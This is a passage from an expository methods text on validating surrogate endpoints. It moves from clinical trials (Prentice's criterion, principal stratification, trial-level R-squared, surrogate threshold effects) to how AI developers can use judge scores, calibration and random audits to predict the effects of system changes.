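*Developing retinal biomarkers* mentions another problem with the proportion explained, which works best when the treatment barely affects the surrogate. The more strongly a drug affects the surrogate, the fewer untreated patients have similar values to compare. In the cholestyramine trial, for example, 106 treated men had cholesterol below 180 milligrams per decilitre after a year, compared with only 7 men on placebo.

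Current versions of the measure divide the indirect effect, which passes through the surrogate, by the total effect. Le Coent, Legrand and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of a Longitudinal Marker as a Surrogate Using Mediation Analysis*, note that there is no agreed threshold, though researchers typically accept a value above 0.8. Their method assumes that the model accounts for everything that influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Randomising treatment doesn't guarantee this, because patients' surrogate values aren't assigned at random.

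### The adjusted association

In *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) extended these proposals with the adjusted association, a measure that later methods kept. It describes how strongly the surrogate and the outcome are associated among patients on the same treatment. When both are continuous, researchers subtract each treatment group's average from its patients' values and correlate what remains. The square of that correlation is the individual-level R-squared.

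Other kinds of data need different formulas. Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, use Kendall's tau when both endpoints are times, such as the time until a tumour grows and the time until death. Kendall's tau reflects how often, in a pair of patients, the one whose tumour grows first also dies first. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe the likelihood reduction factor, which puts different kinds of outcome on a common scale.

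A high adjusted association is useful to a doctor estimating a patient's prognosis. But the association can be high even when the surrogate doesn't capture the whole treatment effect, which Prentice required. In every row of the table above, the death rate is four percentage points higher among patients with an arrhythmia than among those without one, whichever treatment they receive, and this is true of both the drug that saves lives and the drug that kills.

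### Principal stratification

Adjusting for a surrogate is risky because treatment has already affected it. A patient who still has an arrhythmia on the drug has one that resisted treatment, while an untreated patient may have one the drug would have suppressed. Wolfson and Henn (2014), in *Hard, harder, hardest*, explain that comparing such patients can reintroduce the confounding that randomisation removed. In CAST, for example, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress were at lower risk anyway.

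In 2002, the statisticians Frangakis and Rubin proposed an alternative called principal stratification. It classifies patients by the surrogate value they would have without the treatment, S(0), and the value they would have with it, S(1). A patient's pair of values doesn't depend on which treatment the patient receives, so comparing treated and untreated patients with the same pair is as fair as comparing patients of the same age. The arrhythmia example has four groups.

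| Group | Arrhythmia without the drug, S(0) | Arrhythmia with the drug, S(1) | Share if the drug never causes arrhythmia | Share if it causes as many as the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | No | 50% | 30% |
| Suppressed | Yes | No | 30% | 50% |
| Persistent | Yes | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| Provoked | No | Yes | 0% | 20% |

A good surrogate should satisfy causal necessity, which means the treatment doesn't affect the outcome of patients whose surrogate it leaves unchanged (here, the "never" and "persistent" groups). Wolfson and Henn also describe causal sufficiency, which means the treatment does affect the outcome of patients whose surrogate it changes enough.

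Nobody can observe both values for the same patient, because each patient receives only one of the treatments. In the trial, 50% of untreated patients and 20% of treated patients have an arrhythmia, and both columns of shares fit those figures. The drug might therefore provoke arrhythmias in no patients or in one patient in five.

Researchers therefore have to add assumptions. Wolfson and Henn discuss three: that everyone stays alive or uninfected long enough for the surrogate to be measured, that everyone has the same surrogate value without treatment, and that the treatment never moves the surrogate in the wrong direction. The second is plausible for a substance that the body makes only from the drug, but not for arrhythmia. The third would determine the shares in the table, but not which group each patient belongs to, because an untreated patient with an arrhythmia could still be "suppressed"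 or "persistent".

Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. In a panel discussion published as *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected to estimating an HIV vaccine's effect on people who would become infected whether or not they received it. He said nobody knows who these people are, either in the trial or in the next population. Devan Mehrotra defended the method, which his team had specified in advance as the main analysis of a large vaccine trial. The objection seems especially serious for surrogates, because researchers validate a surrogate in order to use it in the next population.

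### What counts as an individual for an AI system

In medicine the individual is a patient. For an AI system, it could be a response, a conversation or a whole model.

Developers often check an automated judge (an AI model that grades answers) by comparing its labels with human labels on the same responses. This differs from Prentice's criterion in two ways. A human label isn't the target outcome, since a rater who marks medical advice as safe doesn't know whether the patient later took the wrong dose. The judge can also agree with human raters overall and still make different mistakes on different versions of the system.

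An example from Schultzberg shows how much the second problem can matter. A judge passes 90% of the good answers from an old version and fails 95% of the bad ones. For the new version, it still fails 95% of the bad answers but passes only 87% of the good ones, perhaps because they are written in a different style. The true share of good answers rises from 63% to 65%, yet the share that the judge passes falls from 58.55% to 58.3%. The judge would still agree with accurate human labels on about 92% of the old answers and 90% of the new ones.

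A correlation across models is further from Prentice's criterion. It can arise because careful developers produce both good scores and good behaviour, and in the invented clinical example the score was still wrong about model A's update despite the correlation. Prentice's criterion compares units that received different treatments but have the same surrogate value. If the units are whole models, developers would need many models with and without the same change.

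A conversation is probably the closest match to a patient, because harm can build up over several replies and the user acts on the whole exchange. The criterion would then require that conversations with the same score lead to harm equally often under the old and new versions. Model A would probably fail this criterion if the judge didn't check for the drug warnings that the update removed, because more of the conversations that passed would lead to harm.

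Nobody can check this with an ordinary offline test, because no conversation has both a score and an outcome. A developer can learn P(S | Z) from the test and P(T | Z) from real use, but not P(T | S, Z), no matter how much of each kind of data they collect.

The score and the outcome can share a unit if the judge scores live conversations and the developer tracks what happens to the users afterwards. Schultzberg's running example is a customer support agent, and the outcome is whether it resolves a problem without handing over to a person or hearing from the customer again within seven days. If a judge also scored those sessions during an A/B test, each session would have a version, a score and an outcome, which are all the data needed to check Prentice's conditions. Schultzberg warns that the errors in the two measurements would then be correlated. An unusually difficult customer, for example,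 might lower both the score and the chance of success.

Harm is more difficult to follow up than a support request, because a developer rarely learns what a patient did after closing the chat. The developer would also need about 240,000 conversations with known outcomes on each version for model A's rise from 10 to 14 harmful answers per 10,000 conversations to be four times its standard error, as Freedman and colleagues recommend.

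Unlike doctors, AI developers can observe both S(0) and S(1), the pair that principal stratification needs, by sending the same opening message to both versions and scoring the replies. They would need to sample several replies from each version, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. They would still see the user's outcome under only one version, and the two conversations would diverge after the first reply.

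### Causal Judge Evaluation

Even when no user outcome is available, a cheap score and a more expensive label can share a unit, the individual response. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use this to correct a cheap judge's scores. They collect expensive labels for a small sample of the current system's responses and fit a curve that predicts the label from the judge's score. The curve can also account for response length, since judges tend to favour long answers. They then apply the curve to the scores of a new version of the system. To audit the predictions, they label a small sample of the new version's responses (they suggest 50 to 200) and test whether the average gap between label and prediction is zero.

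The experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The five systems were a Llama model, the same model rerun with a different random seed, a larger Llama model, a version with a changed prompt, and one instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5, at about 16 times the price, supplied the expensive labels.

The raw scores put 91% of pairs of systems in the right order, and calibration raised this to 94%. Calibration improved the estimates of each system's quality more, reducing the typical error from 0.083 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence intervals based on raw scores never contained the true value in 50 runs, while the best calibrated intervals did so about 95% of the time. With expensive labels for 5% of the responses, evaluating all five systems cost $4.05 instead of $55.

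Three of the four new systems passed the audit. The unhelpful one failed because the calibrated judge overrated it by 0.31, though it still ranked last. In a separate test on programming tasks, the audit also detected a bias when GPT-4o mini graded its own answers.

Landesberg and Narayan state that their condition is weaker than Prentice's. The gap between label and prediction must average zero for each version, but not at each score. If the curve's predictions were 0.1 too high for medical answers and 0.1 too low for coding answers, a version would still pass if the two kinds of answer were equally common. They suggest separate checks for subgroups and for different score ranges, which would need more labels.

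Like a passed test of Prentice's criterion, a passed audit may only mean that the sample was too small to detect a problem. If the gaps had a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit of 100 labels would have a standard error of 0.02 and would usually miss a bias of 0.02. It would miss far more when harms are rare. If 10 in every 10,000 answers were harmful, even a sample of 200 would most likely contain none.

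The main unproved assumption is that the expensive label reflects anything that happens to users. In the main experiment, that label was another AI model's rating of an answer's quality. Landesberg and Narayan expect companies to use human raters or business results instead, and they assume that whatever label a company chooses reflects what people care about. The audit also needs fresh labels for each new version and kind of use. It could make testing in a new domain much cheaper, but developers would still have to do that testing.

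## Trial-level surrogacy

### One trial gives one point

A trial with 5,000 patients yields 5,000 pairs of surrogate and outcome values, enough to estimate how closely the two are related in individual patients. But it yields only one pair of treatment effects. In SHEP, a trial of blood pressure treatment in older people, treatment lowered systolic pressure by an extra 12.4 mmHg and prevented about 24 strokes per 1,000 patients. On a graph of effects on stroke against effects on blood pressure, SHEP is a single point, so it cannot determine the slope of the line relating them.

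One way to choose a line is to assume it also passes through zero, meaning that a drug with no effect on blood pressure has no effect on the risk of stroke. The slope is then the ratio of the two effects, which Buyse and Molenberghs called the relative effect. For SHEP it is 24/12.4, or 1.9 strokes prevented per 1,000 patients for each mmHg, so a drug that lowers pressure by 6 mmHg should prevent about 12 strokes per 1,000 patients. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, call the assumption of a line through zero a strong one to make from a single pair of effects.

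A larger trial would narrow the confidence interval around the ratio, but that interval accounts only for chance differences between patients, not for differences between drugs. A statin trial with a million patients would have measured the ratio of lives saved to LDL cholesterol lowered very precisely, but that ratio would still have been wrong for torcetrapib, which lowered LDL and increased deaths. Measuring how much the ratio varies takes a meta-analysis, which pools several trials (Younes, Claude and Paoletti, 2021, *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses*).

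### The two-stage model

The standard method comes from Buyse and colleagues and has two stages. In the first, researchers estimate both treatment effects separately in each trial. For patient j in trial i, with Z equal to 1 for treatment and 0 for control, the model is

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + ε_Tij.

Here α_i is the effect on the surrogate in trial i, and β_i is the effect on the target outcome. The μ terms are the control group's averages, and the ε terms are each patient's departure from the group average. The squared correlation between the two ε terms is the individual-level R-squared from the previous section.

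In the second stage, researchers ask how β_i varies with α_i across trials. They treat the trials as a sample from a larger population of trials, in which the true effects vary around the averages α and β. Call the variances of those effects d_aa and d_bb, and their covariance d_ab. In a new trial where the effect on the surrogate is α_0, the predicted effect on the outcome is

β + (d_ab / d_aa)(α_0 − α),

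and the true effect varies around that prediction with variance d_bb(1 − R²), where

R² = d_ab² / (d_aa d_bb).

The trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation across trials in true effects on the outcome that effects on the surrogate explain. If it is 1, the effect on the surrogate determines the effect on the outcome exactly, while at 0 a straight-line prediction from the surrogate is no better than guessing the average. A fuller version of the model also uses the control group's average surrogate value, in case a drug prevents more strokes where patients start with higher blood pressure.

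Buyse and colleagues call a surrogate valid if both R-squared values are "sufficiently close to one", but do not specify how close. The prediction also assumes that the new trial belongs to the same population as the old ones, which is a strong assumption when the new drug works differently.

### A worked example

Suppose eight trials have each compared a different blood pressure drug with a placebo in similar patients. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose too that each was so large that its estimates are exact.

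| Trial | Fall in pressure compared with placebo (mmHg) | Strokes prevented per 1,000 patients | Prediction from the line | Prediction from the other seven trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 7.3 |
| C | 5 | 11 | 8 | 7.4 |
| D | 6 | 12 | 10 | 9.7 |
| E | 8 | 14 | 14 | 14.0 |
| F | 9 | 11 | 16 | 17.1 |
| G | 10 | 20 | 18 | 17.4 |
| H | 12 | 23 | 22 | 21.2 |

Plotted on a graph, the eight points rise from lower left to upper right with some scatter. The best-fitting straight line is

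strokes prevented = 2 × fall in pressure − 2.

Each extra mmHg of reduction in blood pressure goes with two more strokes prevented. The drugs in trials B and F prevented fewer strokes than the line predicts, perhaps because they had a harmful effect unrelated to blood pressure.

The squared differences between the eight effects on stroke and their average of 12 add up to 372. The squared distances of the effects from the line add up to 60. The line therefore accounts for 312 of the 372, which gives a trial-level R-squared of 312/372 = 0.84. Because there are only eight trials, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.35 to 0.97.

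Now suppose a ninth drug lowers pressure by 10 mmHg, and nobody has yet counted strokes. The line predicts 18 strokes prevented per 1,000. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the drug's effect should fall 95 times in 100, is

18 ± 2.45 × 3.16 × √(1 + 1/8 + (10 − 7)²/78),

or about 9 to 27. The 3.16 is the typical distance of a trial from the line (the square root of 60/6), and 2.45 is the usual multiplier for a 95% interval with so few trials. Under the root, the 1 stands for the new drug's own scatter around the line. The other two terms allow for error in the line itself, which grows as the new drug moves away from the average fall of 7 mmHg; the 78 is the sum of the squared differences between the eight falls and that average.

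For a drug that lowers pressure by only 4 mmHg, the same formula predicts 6, with an interval from about −3 to 15, so the drug might cause strokes. The lower limit reaches zero at a fall of about 5.2 mmHg, which is the surrogate threshold effect. This is the smallest effect on the surrogate that supports predicting a real effect on the outcome, a measure Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) introduced in *Surrogate threshold effect*. A new trial's estimate of the fall in pressure is also uncertain, so its whole confidence interval should lie beyond the threshold. A fall of 7 mmHg with an interval from 5.8 to 8.2 would qualify, but a fall of 6 mmHg with an interval from 4.8 to 7.2 would not.

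The threshold answers some of the objections to R-squared raised by Gail and colleagues and recounted by Sofeu and Rondeau. Nobody knows what value of R-squared is high enough, whereas a doctor can judge whether drugs commonly lower blood pressure by 5.2 mmHg. The other objection is that, unless R-squared is 1, some uncertainty about the outcome remains however large the new trial is. In the example, even an unlimited number of past trials would only lower the threshold to about 4.1 mmHg, because drugs would still scatter around the line. A large enough trial that counts strokes directly has no such limit.

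R-squared also depends on how much the trials vary. If the eight falls in pressure had been half as spread out, with the same slope and the same scatter around the line, R-squared would have been 0.57 instead of 0.84, even though the surrogate would be no worse at predicting the effect of a typical drug.

### Noise in the estimated effects

Real trials estimate these effects with error. In a trial of SHEP's size, the standard error of the effect on stroke is about 6.7 per 1,000 patients, nearly as large as the standard deviation of the true effects across the eight drugs in the example, which is 7.3. Noise in the stroke effects spreads the points vertically, while noise in the blood pressure effects spreads them horizontally and flattens the fitted line. Both kinds of noise make the relation look weaker than it is.

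Schultzberg gives the size of the loss. If v_S and v_T are the average squared standard errors for the surrogate and the outcome, and the errors in the two are unrelated, the observed R-squared tends towards

R² × d_aa/(d_aa + v_S) × d_bb/(d_bb + v_T).

In the example, d_aa is 11.1 and d_bb is 53.1. Suppose all eight trials were the size of SHEP and had a standard error of 0.6 mmHg for blood pressure. The two fractions would be 0.97 and 0.54, and the true R-squared of 0.84 would appear to be 0.44. With too few strokes in the trials, a reader could easily dismiss a good surrogate.

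Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the variance due to chance, which they can estimate from the standard errors reported for every trial. For the stroke effects, they would see a variance of about 98, subtract the 45 due to chance, and recover the true variance of 53. Random-effects models make the same correction by estimating the chance variation and the true variation together.

The subtraction is right on average but can be badly wrong when there are few trials. With eight trials like these, the observed variance in stroke effects would fall below 45 roughly one time in seven, making the corrected variance negative. In a more realistic example, Sofeu and Rondeau simulated 30 trials of 20 patients each, with a true trial-level R-squared of 0.8, and fitted their own model in two ways. The two fits gave estimates of 0.25 and 0.37, and the confidence intervals around similar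 bootstrap estimates covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

Noise can also make a relation look stronger. A clinical trial estimates a drug's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome from the same patients. If the treated group happens to include healthier people, the drug will look better on both, and across trials the two estimated effects will be correlated for reasons that have nothing to do with the drugs. Researchers therefore have to subtract this shared error from the covariance as well. In simulations with a true R-squared of 0.60, Schultzberg found that ignoring a correlation of 0.3 between the two errors raised the average estimate to 0.86.

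This problem is relevant to the first real example that Buyse and colleagues analysed, chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed or the patient died, and the outcome was survival. They had 1,194 patients but only four trials, so they split the two largest by hospital to get 50 units, the smallest with two patients. The individual-level R-squared was 0.89 and the trial-level R-squared was 0.94.

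In a hospital with a dozen patients, most of the apparent treatment effect is luck, and luck shifts both endpoints in the same direction because patients whose cancer progresses later also die later. A simple regression across such hospitals would give a high R-squared even if the drug's true effects on the two endpoints were unrelated. A random-effects model, which separates luck from true differences, gave a similar R-squared of 0.95, but with a standard error of 0.098 instead of 0.017. The relation is probably real, but much less certain than it appears in the simple regression. All four trials also compared the same two treatments, so the analysis is weak evidence about other drugs.

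Noise also matters when making predictions. *Uncertainty in the Bayesian meta-analysis of normally distributed surrogate endpoints* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) compared several models that used the effect on relapses to predict the effect on worsening disability in 25 multiple sclerosis trials. The simplest model treated the effect on relapses as exact and allowed no scatter around the line relating the two effects. Allowing for scatter nearly doubled the width of the prediction intervals, and also allowing for noise in the estimated effect on relapses made them about 2.4 to 3 times as wide. The central predictions barely changed, so someone using the simplest model would have made similar forecasts with far too much confidence.

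### Leave-one-trial-out checks

A line usually fits the trials used to estimate it better than it fits new ones. To test it more fairly, researchers leave out one trial, fit the line to the rest, and use it to predict the omitted trial's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate. They then check whether the observed effect falls inside the prediction interval, and repeat this for every trial.

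The last column of the table above shows the results of doing this for the invented trials. The prediction is furthest off for trial F. The other seven trials predict 17 strokes prevented per 1,000, with an interval from 10 to 24, and the drug prevented 11, which is just inside the interval. The results of the other seven trials also fall inside their intervals. Leaving out trials also shows how much the result depends on any one of them. Without trial H, which had the largest effects, R-squared drops from 0.84 to 0.75.

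In the multiple sclerosis data, the intervals from almost every model contained the observed effect in 24 of the 25 trials. The exception was a trial by Durelli, in which the drug slowed disability much more than its effect on relapses suggested. Bujkiewicz and colleagues found no explanation in the patients' ages or initial disability, and concluded that they could not call relapse rate a good surrogate. That seems strict, since 95% intervals should miss about one trial in 20 even when the model is right.

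In the simulated trials, Sofeu and Rondeau count a prediction as good if its interval contains the observed effect, and 23 of 29 were good. Passing this test is not very informative when the interval is wide. One of those intervals ran from an 84% reduction in the death rate to a nearly fivefold increase, so almost any drug would have passed.

### Two levels in real cancer trials

*Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) examined two surrogates for overall survival. In early cancer, the surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. In advanced cancer, it was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Treatment effects were measured as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio is the rate of events in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group,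 so 0.93 means the treated group's rate is 7% lower.

The early-cancer analysis covered 10 trials with 10,255 patients. The correlation between the two endpoints was 0.96 in individual patients, and the correlation between treatment effects across trials was 0.94 (R-squared 0.88). The surrogate threshold effect was a hazard ratio of 0.93, so a new treatment that reliably cut recurrences and deaths by more than 7% could be expected to prolong survival. Part of the agreement is built in, because a death counts as an event in both endpoints.

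The 10 trials in advanced cancer had 3,089 patients. The individual-level correlation was lower, at 0.82, and the trial-level correlation was higher, at 0.99. Despite the higher trial-level correlation, the threshold required a larger effect on the surrogate, a hazard ratio of 0.86. The 0.99 also depended heavily on one trial of 150 patients in which the treatment worked extremely well. Without that trial, the correlation fell to 0.74 and the threshold moved to 0.77. The researchers found no flaw in the trial and kept it. They suggest validating surrogates on treatments of varied effectiveness, so that one unusual trial doesn't determine the fitted line.

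The two levels differ more in chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a slow-growing blood cancer. *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* (Simon, Al-Sawaf and colleagues, 2024) summarises an analysis of 12 trials with 4,237 patients. At the individual level, the correlation between progression-free survival at two years and overall survival at five years was 0.97. At the trial level, the R-squared between treatment effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival was 0.56.

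| Cancer and surrogate for overall survival | Individual-level correlation | Trial-level R-squared | Surrogate threshold effect (hazard ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early colorectal, disease-free survival | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Advanced colorectal, progression-free survival | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Advanced colorectal, without one trial | – | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, progression-free survival | 0.97 | 0.56 | – |

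One likely reason for the gap in leukaemia is that patients can take another effective drug when their disease returns. Patients who relapse early still have a worse outlook than those who don't, but a treatment that delays relapse may extend survival only slightly if later treatment would have prolonged their lives anyway. In the CLL14 trial, the drug venetoclax clearly delayed progression compared with older chemotherapy, but the difference in survival was still not statistically significant after six years. Noise may also account for some of the gap, because patients now live so long that trials record few deaths.

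Simon and colleagues describe a similar gap in follicular lymphoma, another slow-growing blood cancer, where progression within two years is a strong predictor of a bad outcome but a poor surrogate for survival. The colorectal study cites a set of trials in which patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, but treatments that shrank more tumours did not reliably prolong survival.

### Neither level implies the other

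These gaps could come from noise or imperfect data, but Schultzberg constructs one example in each direction to prove that the two levels can disagree completely even with perfect data.

In the first example, the whole treatment effect on the outcome passes through the surrogate within every trial, but the effects on the surrogate and the outcome are unrelated across trials. Within each trial, the surrogate is S = δZ + noise and the outcome is T = bS + noise, where Z is treatment and the two noises are independent of each other and of treatment. Once a patient's surrogate value is known, treatment gives no further information about the outcome, so Prentice's criterion holds exactly. The treatment effect is δ on the surrogate and b × δ on the outcome. The values of δ and b vary across four equally common kinds of trial, and higher values of T are better.

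| Kind of trial | Effect on surrogate, δ | Change in outcome per unit of surrogate, b | Effect on outcome, b × δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | +½ | +1 |
| 4 | 2 | −½ | −1 |

Treatment helps in half of the trials where its effect on the surrogate is 1, and in half of the trials where it is 2. The trial-level R-squared is zero, and using the effect on the surrogate to predict whether treatment helps is no more accurate than tossing a coin.

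The example works because b, the relation between surrogate and outcome, changes from trial to trial. If b were the same in every trial, the effect on the outcome would be a constant multiple of the effect on the surrogate, and the trial-level R-squared would be 1. So Prentice's criterion can support predictions about a new trial only with the extra assumption that b is the same there, which no single trial can test.

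In the second example, the treatment effect on the surrogate perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome across trials, but the surrogate does not mediate the effect within them. The surrogate is S = δZ + noise, and the outcome is T = δZ + different, independent noise. Both effects equal δ in every trial, whatever δ is, so the trial-level R-squared is 1. But among patients on the same treatment, those with higher surrogate values do no better than the rest, so the individual-level R-squared is 0. Prentice's criterion also fails because treatment still predicts the outcome among patients with the same surrogate value.

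A family of drugs might lower blood pressure and cause a dry mouth, both in proportion to the drug's strength. Among patients taking the same drug, however, getting a dry mouth might be unrelated to how far blood pressure falls. Researchers then couldn't use dryness to identify which patients had responded, but they could use the average dryness in each trial to work out exactly how much the drug lowered blood pressure. This prediction would fail for a drug from another family, or for one with an ingredient that keeps the mouth moist.

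The second example is encouraging for AI developers. They can't check Prentice's criterion with an offline test, but the test's scores might still predict how changes to a system affect harm in a given domain.

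## Predicting the effect of a change to an AI system from its test scores

A company that has measured the effects of many past changes, both on a test and in live use, can estimate how the two are related and use that relation to decide what to do with the next change. Schultzberg works out a rule for doing this. That work covers only product outcomes, so success there would not be evidence that a safety test works.

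### A rule for releasing changes without a live experiment

For each new change, the company runs the test and measures how far the score moves. It then uses its past changes to calculate the probability that the new change's true effect on the outcome is zero or negative. If that probability is at most, say, 10%, the company ships the change without a live experiment. If the probability that the change helps is at most 10%, the company rejects it. The company runs an A/B test on every other change.

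Schultzberg's running example is a customer support agent with 200 past changes on record. The test score is the share of sampled replies that resolve the request correctly, and the outcome is the share of live requests the agent resolves. The true effects on the score average +0.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2. The true effects on the outcome average +0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so about 43% of changes make resolution worse. The trial-level R-squared between the true effects on the score and those on the outcome is 0.6.

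The measured effects include noise. The test has a standard error of 1 point and the A/B tests have one of 0.3 points, so the reliabilities (the share of the variance in measured effects that is real) are 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 for the test and 0.5 for the A/B tests. The R-squared in the raw records would therefore be about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Correcting for the noise recovers about 0.6 on average, but any single estimate is imprecise. In simulations with 200 changes, where the true R-squared was 0.5 and both reliabilities were 0.5, the corrected estimate was typically off by 0.17 and the raw one by 0.37.

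Given this relation, the predicted effect on resolution is 0.05 + 0.093 × (change in score − 0.5), and the true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22.

| Measured change in test score (points) | Predicted effect on resolution (points) | Chance that the true effect is zero or negative | Decision at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +0.38 | 4% | Ship |
| +2.94 | +0.28 | 10% | Ship (the threshold) |
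| +2 | +0.19 | 19% | A/B test |
| +1 | +0.10 | 33% | A/B test |
| −3.02 | −0.28 | 90% | Kill (the threshold) |

The upper threshold is a version of the surrogate threshold effect. The rule ships 14% of changes and rejects 6%, so about four fifths still need a live experiment. With an R-squared of 0.9, the upper threshold would drop to 1.85 points and 43% of changes could be decided without one. With an R-squared of 0.3, the threshold would be 4.84 points and only 3% could be. A noisier test also raises the threshold, to 5.18 points if the standard error doubles.

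The 10% limit applies to every shipped change, including those right at the threshold. Most shipped changes score above the threshold, so only about 5% of them turn out not to help. A team can lose this margin by adjusting a change until its score just clears the threshold. The rule is also less reliable when the company has few past changes from which to estimate the relation between test scores and effects. In simulations with a 5% limit, the average error rate was about 3%, but the error rate exceeded the limit in 20% of simulated companies with 100 past changes and in 6% of those with 400. The highest error rate for any simulated company was 17%.

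The limit covers the direction of an effect but not its size, so a change with a 96% chance of a slight improvement and a 4% chance of a disaster would pass. A safety team would probably want a separate limit on the chance of serious harm. The limit also covers only one outcome at a time, whereas Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. A change with an independent 5% chance of worsening each of 20 harms would have a 64% chance of worsening at least one.

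### Judges that treat two versions differently

The rule relies on the measured change in score, which usually comes from an AI judge. Schultzberg's judge, for example, passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones. If it does so for both versions, the measured change is the true change multiplied by 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85, so a real gain of 2.0 points appears as 1.7. This doesn't harm the rule if the factor is the same for every change, because the threshold shrinks in proportion and the R-squared stays the same. If the company replaces the judge or rewrites its criteria partway through the record, the factor will vary and the relation will usually look weaker than it is.

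Judge error that differs between the two versions distorts the comparison much more. When the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good answers, the real gain of 2.0 points appears as a loss of 0.25. Good answers make up 65% of the new version's output, so missing an extra 3% of them lowers the measured score by 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points, more than the 1.7-point gain that would otherwise have appeared.

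Running more test tasks doesn't correct the error, because the estimate converges on the wrong value. With 1,000 tasks per version, this judge's scores would show a real gain of 1.6 points as a loss 58% of the time, and with unlimited tasks they always would. People can correct the error by labelling a sample of answers from both versions and estimating the judge's accuracy on each version. If the company knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most three points between versions, a measured change of −0.25 points is compatible with any true change from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

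Such differences are plausible. Schultzberg cites evidence that AI models favour their own writing when they act as judges, so switching to a model related to the judge could raise the score in a way that a prompt edit would not.

False alarms can also distort a safety judge's results, because most answers are harmless. Suppose an update halves the share of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%, and the judge catches 90% of them in both versions. If it wrongly flags 1% of the old version's harmless answers and 2% of the new version's, the measured rate of harm rises from 1.9% to 2.4%. The new version might trigger the extra alarms merely by discussing risks more openly.

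### Mixing different kinds of change

The past changes must be of the same kind as the new one. In an example adapted from Schultzberg, half of the changes a company has recorded are prompt edits and half are model upgrades. On average, prompt edits change neither the score nor the outcome, while upgrades raise both by six points. Within each kind, the effects on the score and on the outcome are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of one point. The R-squared is zero within each kind but 0.81 when the two are combined.

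The correlation exists only because upgrades beat prompt edits on both measures, so it does not help distinguish a good upgrade from a bad one. In a simulation, one kind of change had an R-squared of 0.72, a second had 0.02, and the pooled figure was 0.27. When the company applied a rule fitted to the pooled data to the second kind, it shipped 9.8% of those changes, and 10.6% of the shipped changes did not help, against a limit of 5%. A rule fitted to the second kind alone would have required a gain of 13.5 points and sent every change of that kind to an A/B test.

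Comparing a benchmark with human preferences across models from many developers is an extreme case of pooling, because those models differ enormously in capability.

A company can look for the problem by fitting a separate line to each kind of change, or by checking predictions against changes it left out of the analysis. But it can only separate the kinds it has thought of. In another simulation, a fifth of the changes belonged to an unrecognised group whose test scores were more weakly related to their effects. The estimated R-squared was nearly right (0.34, compared with a true value of 0.33), but 26% of shipped changes did not help, when the limit was 10%.

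### Why the rule needs random audits

Once a company starts using the rule, it no longer measures outcomes for the changes it ships on test scores alone. In the running example, the company runs A/B tests only for score changes between −3.02 and +2.94 points. If engineers find ways to raise the score without helping customers, the largest gains will be the most suspect, and the company will have no outcome data for them.

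Schultzberg simulated this with 150 proposed changes per round. From the seventh round on, outcomes got steadily worse as a change's true score gain rose above two points. The simulated company kept shipping about 19 changes a round, and about six of them (31%) were harmful, although the limit was 10%. A statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulated histories, which was lower than its false-alarm rate before the problem began.

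The remedy is to measure the outcomes of a random sample of shipped changes anyway. This need not delay releases, because the company can keep a small random group of users on the old version while everyone else gets the new one. When the company measured outcomes for 40% of shipped changes, it detected the problem in 96% of histories, typically after three or four rounds. The number of harmful changes shipped after the problem began fell from 59 to 23 per history.

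An estimate can pass an audit and still contain an error that matters, because the check may be too weak to detect it. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) demonstrates this with an email-marketing experiment on 64,000 customers, using an early signal in place of later purchases. The estimated effect was biased by about 25%, but a statistical check for such bias raised a warning in only 11% of random splits of the data.

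### Evidence from headlines and a bank's support agents

Schultzberg tried the full method on public records from Upworthy, a media site that used to test several headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. The analysis used 183 headline changes, each from a separate experiment. An AI judge, GPT-4o mini, rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline described what readers would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

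After correction for measurement noise, the R-squared between ratings and clicks was 0.023. The fitted rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to ship a headline without an A/B test, so all 183 changes went to a test. Noise can't explain the weak relation, because with reliabilities of 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for clicks, the raw R-squared should have been about two thirds of the true one.

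The more likely explanation is that the judge rated the wrong quality, since a headline that reveals the point of a story can be very informative and leave little reason to click. The result shows that a precisely measured score can fail to predict an outcome, and that the rule then correctly falls back on experiments. It doesn't show that a judge asked about clicks would also fail. The experiments also involved no change to an AI system, and because no change was shipped under the rule, they could not test whether the rule achieves its promised error rate. Each of the ten kinds of headline change had between 9 and 27 examples, too few to establish or rule out a relation within any one kind.

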